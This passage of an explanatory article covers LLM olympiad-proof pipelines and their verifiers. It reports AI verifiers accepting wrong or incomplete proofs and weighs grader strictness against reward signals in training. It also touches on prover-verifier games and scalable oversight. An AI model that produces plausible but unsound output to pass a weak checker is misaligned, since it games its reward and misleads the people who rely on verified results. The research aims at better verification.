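Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline produced many such proofs. Luong and colleagues tested it on 30 advanced problems. It returned solutions to 28 of them, each accepted by its verifier five times in a row, but most were completely wrong. When Dang and colleagues ran the pipeline, it accepted 15 solutions, and an automatic grader gave 14 of them full marks. One likely reason for the difference is that Luong and colleagues let the pipeline start up to 100 times per problem, which gave its verifier many more chances to accept a wrong solution.

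The one bad solution in Dang and colleagues' run proves two partial results and includes an admission that the final step could not be proved. The pipeline's verifier accepted it in six of 20 further checks, but rejected it all 20 times after the researchers removed the admission. The verifier seems to have checked whether the partial results were true, but not whether they solved the problem. Comparing the solution with the problem statement should catch this, just as it should catch the altered theorems that QED's developers saw.

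To address this problem, Dang and colleagues extract up to three important claims from a proof and check them separately. Fresh copies of the model, which don't see the original proof, try to prove each claim and its negation. For Solution A to √(x + 3) = x − 3, one claim might be that every root of the squared equation solves the original. A fresh copy could disprove it with x = 1. The solver would then receive the negation as a proven fact and have a reason to change its approach.

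Removing this stage lowered the score with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the advanced problems from 55% to 34.3%, even with up to 2.1 million tokens per problem. This is good evidence that the stage helps, but it doesn't show that the grader improves when the flawed proof is no longer in its context, because the stage also gives the solver useful lemmas.

A more direct test gives weaker support. The model tried to settle 73 claims, once in isolation and once with the original problem and two earlier attempts included. It settled 30 in isolation and 25 with the extra text. Dang and colleagues stress that 20 of the 30 successes became failures when they added the text, but 15 of the 43 failures must also have become successes. If the text made no difference, a gap at least as large as 20 against 15 would occur by chance about half the time.

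Their grader is also deliberately strict. On the 1,000 graded solutions in IMO-Bench, it accepted 17.2% of those that human graders had given five points or fewer and rejected 26.1% of those given more than five. A version that also saw three attempted solutions matched human marks more often, but it accepted 26.9% of the lower-scoring solutions and led to worse results in the pipeline. Rejecting a valid proof during a search usually only adds another round, but in training it also teaches the model to avoid a valid argument, so the best grader for a search may not be the best source of rewards.

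### Prover-verifier games

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) connects this kind of training with prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues studied in 2021 and Kirchner and colleagues in 2024. In these games, a prover learns to give answers that a verifier can check, and the verifier learns from labels known to be correct. DeepSeekMath-V2 has a similar structure, with a generator as the prover, but its last rounds of training used labels the system produced itself.

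Experts can still check a sample of those labels for competition problems. When no expert can solve a problem, developers face a version of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models whose work people can't fully check. Lean can supply reliable labels in some cases. *Honesty Is a Race* cites one project that rewards a model for refuting a statement only when Lean has verified the model's counterexample.
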